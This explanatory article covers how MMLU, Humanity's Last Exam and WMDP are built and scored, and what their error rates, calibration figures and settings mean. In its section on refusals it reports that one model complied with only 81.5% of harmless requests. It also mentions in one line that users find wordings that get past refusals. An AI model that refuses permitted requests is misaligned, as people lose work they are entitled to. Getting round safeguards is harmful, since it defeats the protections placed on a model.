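# MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and WMDP: what the benchmarks measure and how AI developers and governments use them

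## How a question-and-answer benchmark turns answers into a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the most familiar kind is a list of questions with known answers. A tester puts each question to the model, marks the reply against an answer key and reports accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Some developers and government bodies also treat them as evidence of how dangerous a model might be, which is a much more demanding use than ranking models.

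Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They built it because models were catching up with people on earlier language tests within about a year of each test's release, and because those tests covered everyday language more than subjects people have to study. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It is meant to measure what a model has absorbed in pretraining, the phase in which it learns from a huge body of text. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

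The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025, after the best models had passed 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 specialists. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Its makers meant it to be the final broad academic test of the closed kind, in which every question has one checkable answer.

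The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option questions on knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues, who introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), wrote it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. After unlearning, a developer hopes the model will score near 25% on WMDP, the level of chance, with its MMLU score unchanged. The Center for AI Safety also led this project, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, is an author of all three tests.

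### One question from prompt to mark

Here is an invented question: "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Earth." The answer key lists C.

The tester first turns the question and its options into a prompt, the text that the model receives. Hendrycks and colleagues opened every prompt with a line saying that multiple-choice questions about the subject, with answers, would follow. They then gave the question and its options, and ended with "Answer:". A prompt that contains nothing else is zero-shot. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples before the question, so that the model has a pattern to continue. This involves no retraining, but five examples raised the largest GPT-3's score from about 37.7% to 43.9%. Five remains the usual number for MMLU, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses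 answers from 4,272 models that a public leaderboard had collected in that format.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the tester can read off the probabilities of the four letters after "Answer:" without having the model write a sentence. For example, they might be 0.21 for A, 0.04 for B, 0.68 for C and 0.07 for D. The tester takes the highest, C, as the model's answer and gives it one mark if it is correct. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way, and Li and colleagues did the same for WMDP, using zero-shot prompts.

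If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.68, it gets the question right every time when the tester takes its most likely letter, but in only about 68 runs out of 100 when it draws an answer at random from its own probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends using the probability itself, 0.68, as the question's score, because that removes the luck of a single draw. The choice of method can change the expected total as well as its random variation. In one of the paper's examples, a set of true-or-false questions yields an expected 67% when the model draws its answers and 75% when the tester always takes the more likely option.

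A tester can also score the text of each option ("Mercury") instead of its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports MMLU accuracy both ways for three sizes of Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind. The two methods can give different scores because a small model may connect the question with Mercury but not connect Mercury with the letter C.

Probabilities are not always available, and many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer. In these cases, the tester uses a program to extract a letter from the model's written response. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, scored MMLU by checking whether the option the model wrote exactly matched the one in the answer key. Under a strict program, a model that replies "It is Mercury" can be marked wrong even if Mercury is correct, because the reply contains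 no letter. Testers use instructions to guard against this. For example, the prompt in *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a version of MMLU in Latvian and Giriama, requires the entire response to be one letter from A to D.

When a question has no answer options, there is no letter to extract. Suppose the question becomes "How many Earth days does Mercury take to go round the Sun?", with 88 in the key. One model writes "88", another "87.97 days", and a third "about three months". A program that compares strings accepts only the first. Most HLE questions have this form, so HLE uses a model grader, a language model that decides whether a free-text answer matches the key. Phan and colleagues used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives the question, the reply and the correct answer, copies the final answer from the reply, compares it with the key and returns yes or no. Phan and colleagues instruct it not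 to solve the problem itself, to allow a small margin on numbers, and to return no wherever there is ambiguity, so "87.97 days" should pass and "about three months" should not.

Automatic grading is quite reliable when the grader has the answer key. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compares graders of different strength on exam questions and finds that a grader's ability hardly matters as long as it has the official answer or marking scheme. Without either, reliability collapses and scores go up. Some errors still occur. For *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), researchers checked 200 automatically graded answers by hand and found one extraction error, where the program returned nothing although the model had answered "Singapore Island, 55", and one grading error, where the grader took two South African football stadiums for the same place. That error rate is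 small enough for comparing models whose scores are far apart, but the researchers warn that such mistakes may cluster on obscure names and ambiguous questions, and HLE has plenty of obscure material.

### Sampling error and guessing

A score of 75% on 400 questions depends partly on which 400 questions the authors happened to write. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how far the score would move with another draw. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is

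√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. With p = 0.75 and n = 400 this is √(0.1875/400), or about 0.0217. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which makes 4.2 percentage points: the score is compatible with anything from about 71% to 79%. On 100 questions, the smallest size of a subject in MMLU, the margin grows to 8.5 points. On all of MMLU's 14,079 test questions it shrinks to 0.7.

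In HLE's first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Grok 2, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 3.0%. The 0.3-point difference is smaller than its margin of error, about 0.9 points, so the results don't justify ranking one model above the other. Phan and colleagues warn against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress.

Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions. Suppose one model scores 75% and the other 80% on the same 400 questions. If the tester treats the results as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is 5.8 points, so the 5-point gap could be due to chance. But models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so Miller subtracts the scores question by question. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5, the margin falls to 4.1 points, and the 5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

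The simple formula can also understate the uncertainty, because it assumes that the questions are independent. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test, the standard error was about three times as large. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since proposed more elaborate statistical models for the same purpose and tried them on the results of 22 leading models. All of these methods measure only the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be chosen, so they don't account for errors in the answer key or for a model that has seen the questions before.

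Guessing is a separate matter, because it pushes the score in a known direction. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share c of the questions and picks blindly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy a is then c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives the correction for guessing:

c = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

Correcting for guessing on four-option questions turns a score of 86% into (0.86 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 81%, and GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU into about 25%. The correction is accurate only if a model guesses blindly among all four options when it doesn't know the answer. A model that could rule out exactly two wrong options on every question and guessed between the other two would score about 50%, which the formula corrects to 33%, even though the model knew none of the answers outright. Published MMLU scores are normally uncorrected.

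Guessing adds less to a score on HLE. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the set and have at least five options each, so a blind guesser would get at most 4.8% overall. GPT-4o scored even lower, at 2.7%, because HLE was built from questions that it and other models of the day had got wrong.

### Calibration error

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Accuracy alone does not show whether the model was sure of its answers. To calculate calibration error, the tester groups answers of similar confidence and finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The tester then squares these differences, averages the squares weighted by group size, and takes the square root. The result is called root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error.

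Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets two right, or 40%, so the gap is 50 points. It states 60% on the other five and again gets two right, so the gap is 20 points. The root-mean-square calibration error is √(0.5 × 0.50² + 0.5 × 0.20²) = √0.145, or about 38%. This is higher than the plain average of the two gaps, 35%, because squaring gives more weight to the larger gap. A model that got the same number right but stated 40% confidence on every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with an error of zero.

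A model's confidence can be taken from the probability it assigns to its answer or from a percentage it writes down. Hendrycks and colleagues used the probability of the chosen letter for GPT-3, and found that confidence differed from accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence (there are 46, in 23 pairs). On HLE, the model has to write a percentage after its answer, and the grader enters 100 if the figure is missing. The first eight models that Phan and colleagues list had calibration errors between 73% and 89%. OpenAI's o1 had 8.0% accuracy and an error of 83%, which is about the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it gave 91% confidence on every question.

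Phan and colleagues call such figures indicative of hallucination, the confident invention of false answers, but the two are only loosely linked. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases: a model that is always wrong with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of zero, and a model that is always right with 0% stated confidence has an error of 100%.

### Settings that change a score

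A model does not have one score on a test. It has a score under particular settings, and developers choose them.

Reasoning effort is how much working-out a model may write before its final answer. More of it usually helps on hard questions but makes the model more expensive to run. In the first HLE runs, reasoning models wrote far more text than others and scored higher. Tools such as web search or a calculator change what the test measures, since a model with search can look up what it does not know. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports a score of 36.0% on HLE for the company's model and states the conditions needed to interpret it: no tools, a reasoning effort of 512, and a temperature (the setting for how much chance enters into the choice of words) of 0.7.

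The same document shows how hard it is to keep conditions equal. In its table for base models (models before the final rounds of training), Reflection scores one test by probabilities and another by written answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Beam answers without examples (zero-shot) while its rivals get five, and several of the rivals' scores come from their own developers' reports. Reflection marks all this in the table and its notes, but a reader who looks only at the figures in bold will miss it.

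Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces noise without changing the expected score. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. If a question instead counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the score rises. For example, a model with a 30% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time. "Pass@1" means that only single attempts count. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the number of repeats and the use of tools for each test in the company's main index.

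Refusals matter most for WMDP because developers train models to decline dangerous requests. This training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. Beam, for example, complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests in Reflection's safety tests. If the tester extracts a letter from the model's written answer, a refusal normally counts as wrong. The model can't refuse if the tester instead reads the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. A low WMDP score from written answers can therefore reflect either ignorance or refusals, so readers need to know how many times the model refused.

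NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guideline in early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests are only beginning to emerge.

### Knowledge, answers and what a person could do

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest attainable score that the test no longer separates them. That maximum is below 100% if the answer key contains errors. MMLU was already saturated when HLE appeared. Artificial Analysis now lists the full HLE among its legacy tests, along with a harder test derived from MMLU, and uses a selection of 1,000 HLE questions in its main index.

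Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, either in training or through a web search during the test. A contaminated score partly measures memory of the test. The usual defence is a held-out set of questions, which the benchmark's developers keep private so that no model can train on them.

A proxy is something researchers measure in place of what they care about when that is dangerous or hard to measure. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing questions on how to make a weapon would help people who want to make one, so Li and colleagues ask about related knowledge and assume that a model that does poorly on those questions also knows little about making weapons.

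A multiple-choice score is only indirect evidence of what a model can do, what it will answer and what a person could do with its help. Letter probabilities give a fair view of what a model knows, but a model can know a fact and fail to use it. When prompted, GPT-3 could give the correct order of arithmetical operations and then complete "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A model may also refuse to share what it knows until a user finds a wording that gets past the refusal. What a person could do with the model's help also depends on that person's skill, materials and patience. Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They write that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into the steps that a weapon requires.

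Rules for dangerous models still need a cutoff. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level at which the developer must strengthen them. A threshold might be whether a model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. Such help is called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than without it. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to give one group the model and a comparable group only the usual sources, then compare how far each gets.

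## MMLU and its 57 subjects of exam questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free sources on the internet. They took practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for postgraduate study, and for the US Medical Licensing Examination, along with questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. This let Hendrycks and colleagues cover a very wide range of subjects without writing new questions, but as a result MMLU contains mistakes from the sources and others introduced in copying.

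The 57 subjects fall into four groups: the humanities (including law and philosophy), the social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and a mixed group that includes medicine and business. Some fields appear at several levels, such as mathematics, which has elementary, high school and college subjects. One professional law question describes an encyclopedia salesman who ignores a sign warning salesmen to keep out, is injured by an explosive buried in the driveway, and wants damages from the owner. The model has to choose the option that gives both the right verdict and the right legal reason.

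Hendrycks and colleagues report 15,908 questions in total. Five per subject serve as the solved examples in few-shot prompts, 1,540 form a validation set for adjusting settings, and 14,079 make up the test itself. (The parts add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total.)

Most earlier language tests came with a large training set, so a model could practise on thousands of similar questions first. MMLU has no such set because it was designed to measure what a model had already learned from reading, much as people learn law more from books and lectures than from practice exams. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, also reports an experiment with extra training. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, scored 32.8% on professional law after training on about 2,000 extra law questions. When it was also trained on 1.6 million summaries of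 court cases, its score rose only to 36.1%.

### The first scores and the expert estimate

The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what random guessing would give. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA has only 11 billion parameters but scored 48.9%, because its developers had already trained it to answer other sets of questions.

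GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject. It got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and it did better in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%). Nine of its ten worst subjects were STEM subjects that involve a lot of mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted MMLU to reveal such gaps, which don't show in the overall average.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two human scores for comparison. Workers without specialist knowledge on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scored 34.5%. The expert score, 89.8%, is an estimate. For exams with published results, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was around 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the others, they made what they call an educated guess, and then they combined the figures. The estimate describes an imaginary panel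 with a top candidate for every subject. No group of experts took MMLU, so a model that scores 90% has only exceeded a partly guessed figure.

### Three programs, three scores for LLaMA

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included MMLU as one of its four tests. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff then ran the same models through three programs meant to measure MMLU accuracy. One was adapted from the code that Hendrycks and colleagues had published. Another came from HELM, Stanford University's large comparison of models. The third, which had produced the leaderboard's scores, was the Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research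 group.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower under the Harness than under the original code, and went from leading Falcon-40B by about 8 points to trailing it.

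The prompts differed slightly. Those in the original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, which the Harness left out. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before the question, and the Harness also put "Choices:" before the options. All three prompts included five solved examples.

The programs also differ in how they determine a model's answer. Suppose that on the question about the planet with the shortest orbit, a model gives the word "The" a probability of 0.30 after "Answer:", C (Mercury, the correct option) 0.25, A 0.15, and B and D less. The original code compares only the four letters, so it picks C and marks the answer correct. HELM has the model write its most probable continuation, which starts with "The" instead of the expected letter, so the answer is marked wrong. The five solved examples make such misses rarer, which fits the close agreement between HELM and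 the original code.

The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. Mercury". An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces of text, so each extra piece makes it smaller. If each piece had a probability of 0.5, an answer of eight pieces would get about 0.004 and an answer of twelve about 0.0002. A long correct answer can therefore score lower than a short wrong one. The program can offset this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of pieces, but this gives the tester another setting to choose.

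Scoring whole answers also means a weak model doesn't have to match its answer to a letter, which may be why GPT-NeoX-20B gained 7 points under the Harness while LLaMA-65B lost 15. A software fault probably affected the scores too. In the leaderboard's discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the version of the Harness in use split text into pieces incorrectly for LLaMA, and that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average. Hugging Face did not test the prompt, the scoring method and this fault separately, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

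Volunteers rewrote the Harness to follow the original code, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. But developers could still choose the test conditions for the scores they announced themselves. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, criticised developers for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. It cited a Google post about the model Gemini Ultra, which used chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Stanford instead tested models with one simple prompt and published every prompt and answer.

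### Errors in MMLU's answer key

A standard program cannot correct a wrong answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. They published the result as MMLU-Redux, which keeps the original questions and labels each one as sound or faulty.

The checkers reviewed each question in a fixed order, first asking whether it was clear and complete and then whether its options were clear. If so, they worked out how many options were correct, and if there was exactly one, they compared it with the answer key. They looked for the question's original source and the answer it gave, but made the final decision themselves. When they couldn't find the source, they used textbooks, government websites and similar authorities. They could mark a question as needing more expertise than they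 had.

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. In virology, the worst subject, 57 of the 100 rechecked questions were.

| Fault | All of MMLU (estimate) | Virology (of 100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% | 33 |
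| Total | 6.49% | 57 |

The most common fault overall is an unclear question, often because something is missing. One econometrics question refers back to the model in "equation 16" but does not include the equation. In college chemistry, some questions that ran over several lines in the source were copied wrongly, so part of the question became option A and option D was lost. Other questions lost their correct answer when five options were cut to four. The professional law questions are based on US law but do not say so, and in one formal logic question, a formula is marked correct while an equivalent one with fewer brackets is marked wrong. In virology, most of the faults are wrong answers in the key, many of them to quite simple questions. Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the virology questions were copied from a textbook.

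Virology has only 166 questions, so its 57% error rate adds less than 0.7 percentage points to MMLU's overall error rate. Professional law has 1,534, more than a tenth of the test, and experts found faults in 18 of the 100 they checked. Gema and colleagues weighted each subject by its size, and on their figures law accounts for about 30% of MMLU's faulty questions. This weighting also makes their estimate higher than the unweighted share of faulty questions in the sample, which is 5.9% (338 of 5,700). Because the estimate depends so heavily on 100 law questions, it has a sampling margin of roughly one percentage point either way.

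Some of the labels depend on judgement. Three checkers labelled the questions in five of the worst subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Different checkers could therefore change the 57% figure for virology, though hardly by enough to make the subject usable.

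Removing the faulty questions raised virology scores sharply. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model went from 57% to 93%, and from 16th place to first. Gema and colleagues present the change in rank as evidence that errors distort comparisons between models, but the new ranking is very weak. Only 43 sound virology questions remained, and the ten models compared scored between 86% and 93% on them, or 37 to 40 correct answers. Llama tied for first with three other models. The old rank also covers the whole Stanford leaderboard, while the new one covers only these ten models.

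Another of their examples must have a different cause. GPT-4's score in human sexuality appears to fall from 91% to 43% once the faulty questions are removed. But a score of 43% on the 83 sound questions means 47 wrong answers, so GPT-4 could have scored at most 64% on the subject's full set of 131. Something besides the answer key must also have changed, perhaps the way a program extracted GPT-4's answers. The evidence better supports the conclusion that scores in the worst subjects are badly wrong and that the average over all 57 is affected much less.

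Gema and colleagues also tried to find the errors automatically, with little success. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, flagged 83% of the faulty questions when given passages from Wikipedia, but it also flagged so many sound ones that people would still have had to check its results.

### Scores near the top

Scores on MMLU rose quickly and then levelled off. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the plateau to March 2023, when GPT-4 reached 86.4%. More than a year later, the leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta still mostly scored between 86% and 87%. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in mid-2024 when it wrote out its reasoning, and by January 2025 the best models had passed 90%, exceeding the expert estimate.

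A model that answers every sound question correctly would still lose points on the flawed ones. It gets no mark when the key is wrong, and it matches the key by luck a quarter of the time when no option is correct and half the time when two are. At the error rates above, these questions would lower its score by about 2.7 points. Unclear questions could lower it by up to about 2 more, depending on how often the model guesses the intended meaning. The highest score a model could reach by answering correctly is therefore roughly 95% to 97%, so a model at 91% has only about 4 to 6 points left to gain.

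Faulty questions can also produce different scores for two models with the same knowledge. If one matches the answer key on 60% of them and the other on 30%, their MMLU scores will differ by almost 2 points. The usual sampling margin for a score of 90% is half a point, so a 2-point gap would look like a real difference. A model can also gain from having seen leaked questions, because if it has memorised the key, it reproduces the key's mistakes. Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on the faulty questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggest memorisation as a possible reason. In both subjects, though, the most common fault was having more than one correct option, and a model can often match the key on such a question without having seen it.

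The prompt also affects scores at this level. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo, its predecessor, by 2.2 points when both wrote out their reasoning and by 0.5 when both answered directly. Across 24 reasonable wordings of the prompt, a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by as much as 11. A difference of a point or two between models scoring in the high eighties or above is too small to show which one knows more.

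### MMLU-Pro: ten options and harder questions

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to widen the gaps between models' scores again. They merged the 57 subjects into 14 and gave the MMLU questions to eight small models. They discarded 5,886 questions, or 42%, as too easy because more than four of the models answered them correctly. They then added harder problems from a website of science exercises and from two collections of university-level problems, TheoremQA and SciBench.

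Next they used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. An option meant to be wrong can turn out to be right, so they had Gemini 1.5 Pro flag suspicious ones for human experts to check. Among the questions from MMLU alone, the experts found 1,953 such options. They also found 350 wrong answers and 385 unusable questions in that group, together about 9% of the MMLU questions left after the filter. A high rate is to be expected because models tend to "fail" a question whose answer key is wrong, which makes the question more likely to survive the filter. The finished test has 12,032 questions, 83% of which have ten options. Gema and colleagues say that some of MMLU's errors remain in it.

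GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo 86.5% and 63.7%, and Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, 62.7% and 35.4%. The extra answer options explain only a little of the drop, because after correcting for guessing, GPT-4o still drops by about 16 points and Llama-3-8B by about 23 instead of 27. Most of the drop comes from harder questions and more tempting wrong answers.

MMLU-Pro also measures a somewhat different ability. Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU, and it slightly lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU. Many of the new questions need several steps of calculation, which is hard for a model that has to answer with a letter straight away. Experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to arithmetic. MMLU-Pro scores depended less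 on the wording of the prompt, varying by about 2 points across the same 24 versions.

MMLU-Pro worked as intended for a while, widening the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to 9 points. Hugging Face used it on the Open LLM Leaderboard from June 2024 but has since archived the leaderboard. In January 2026, about a year and a half after MMLU-Pro came out, Artificial Analysis removed it from its main index, along with a mathematics test and a coding test. VentureBeat reported that the leading models had become too good for such tests to separate them. With the replacement tests, the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped the science test GPQA Diamond for the same reason.

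Researchers can make multiple-choice questions harder by adding options. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes MMLU-Robust, which gradually adds more options to MMLU-Pro questions so that researchers can study how a model's internal activity changes as questions get harder. This is useful for an experiment, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key.

### Who still uses MMLU in 2026

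MMLU has largely lost its value for comparing the best models in English, but it still has other uses. Small models still have room to improve on it. Researchers use it to check whether unlearning has left a model's other abilities intact. It also has a long record of scores, so it is convenient for research on how to test models.

The multilingual versions of MMLU have probably remained the most useful. They put the same questions to a model in different languages, so a lower score in Yoruba than in English points to a weakness in Yoruba, provided the translation is good. Artificial Analysis still bases its separate multilingual index on Global-MMLU-Lite, which has about 400 four-option questions in each of 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. MMLU-ProX translates MMLU-Pro into 29 languages, with experts checking the translations. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of whether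 models can predict their own performance, uses only the MMLU-ProX languages it describes as the hardest, among them Zulu, Wolof and Telugu.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 54 benchmarks, including MMMLU, another multilingual version of MMLU. The models ran as agents, so they could use tools and work in several steps. Gemini models with access to a search engine sometimes started with the right answer but replaced it after finding conflicting information online, notably on MMMLU and a biology test. The study also found that a single factor explained most of the variation in scores across the 54 benchmarks, so adding another test of general ability often changes a ranking little.

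Translated versions of MMLU keep its weaknesses. If a question has the wrong answer in the English key, its Swahili translation does too. A law question based on the unstated assumption that US law applies is even less suitable for testing how useful a model is to someone in Kenya, and a low score on it may have little to do with how well the model knows Swahili.

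## How Humanity's Last Exam was written, graded and scored

MMLU's makers collected existing questions. For HLE, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked specialists to write new ones and accepted only those that the leading models of late 2024 failed, so those models could be expected to score low on the benchmark.

According to Wikipedia's article on the exam, Hendrycks got the idea from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought that tests such as MMLU were too easy. Reuters reported the plan in September 2024. The preprint by Phan and colleagues describes how the organisers carried it out, as does a version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

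### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author, which is why the paper's author list is very long. Contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

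Contributors had to supply a question, its answer, a detailed explanation of the solution, and their name and affiliation. The question had to be original, or at least combine published facts in a way that took some work, and a simple web search was not supposed to turn up the answer. It also needed one short answer that experts in the field would accept. The organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction, so HLE can't be used in place of WMDP.

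GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 then attempted each question. Two other OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, also attempted the text-only questions. GPT-4o compared the replies with the contributor's answer. A question without answer options passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be luck. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

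Reviewers with graduate degrees, whom Scale AI found through its Outlier platform, then read the questions that had passed. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, each with a score from 0 to 5 and comments to help the contributor improve it. Reviewers could accept a question below graduate level if the models failed it, and could also accept a handful of riddles and film questions. A review took three to five minutes on average, and reviewers did not have to check an answer that would take them more than five minutes to work out, so wrong answers could easily get through.

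For the second round, the organisers picked the most thorough reviewers from the first and worked with them to choose the best questions. They marked down questions that were hard only because they needed a long calculation or a computer program, which the models could not run.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Attempts to submit a question | more than 70,000 |
| Questions that the models failed | about 13,000 |
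| Candidates after the first review round | about 6,000 |
| Public questions after the second round | 2,700 |
| Final public set, April 2025 | 2,500 |

The organisers also kept a set of questions private. The figure of 2,700 and the dates of the later corrections come from Scale Labs, the Scale AI site that hosts the official ranking. Until 21 March 2025, members of the public could report errors in the published questions through the organisers' "bug bounty". The organisers checked each report by hand, sometimes with the question's author, and removed the errors they could confirm.

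The organisers also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. They tested models with and without web search, and a person inspected any question that a model got wrong without search but right with it. The organisers replaced some of the deleted questions with others from a reserve and fixed the set at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025. Scores on the corrected set were close to the earlier ones.

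### The mix of subjects and two sample questions

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed group for 9% each, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. A model that improves by 10 points in mathematics therefore gains about 4 points overall, while the same improvement in engineering adds 0.4. Contributors labelled their questions with more than a hundred subjects, including chess, musicology and classical ballet. About 14% of the questions require the model to read an image, and 24% are multiple-choice.

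One published sample question is about a pair of small oval bones that hummingbirds have near the tail, each embedded in a sheet of tendon. A model has to state how many paired tendons this bone supports. It can hardly work that out from general principles, so it must have absorbed the anatomical literature or be able to infer the number from something close to it.

Another sample question, from computer science, needs almost no specialist facts. It describes a random process on a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The process starts on one line. At each step it picks one end of the line at random and moves it to a random neighbour of the other end. The task is to choose, from five classes of graph such as "all connected graphs", the class for which the process always settles into a state where every position is equally likely. Someone who has taken a course on random processes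 could solve it with pen and paper.

HLE's total score therefore mixes rare facts with hard reasoning, and a model can raise it by improving at either.

### How a reply becomes a score

The prompt requires the model to write an explanation before its answer and confidence. The grader, o3-mini, must also give a reason for each yes-or-no judgment.

The grader's instructions forbid it to solve the problem, but it sometimes has to do mathematics anyway. In an example that Phan and colleagues print, the key gives

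cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n)))

and the model's answer was cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The two look quite different, but they are equal for every n that makes sense in the problem. (For n = 3, both are 1/6.) The grader found this with a half-angle formula and marked the answer correct.

Graders can disagree on borderline cases, such as how many decimal places are enough, so Scale Labs asks anyone who reports an HLE score to publish the grader and prompt they used. Marking a correct answer as wrong mattered even more while the organisers were collecting questions, because it would let in a question that the model could answer. They warned reviewers that the automatic check sometimes made this mistake.

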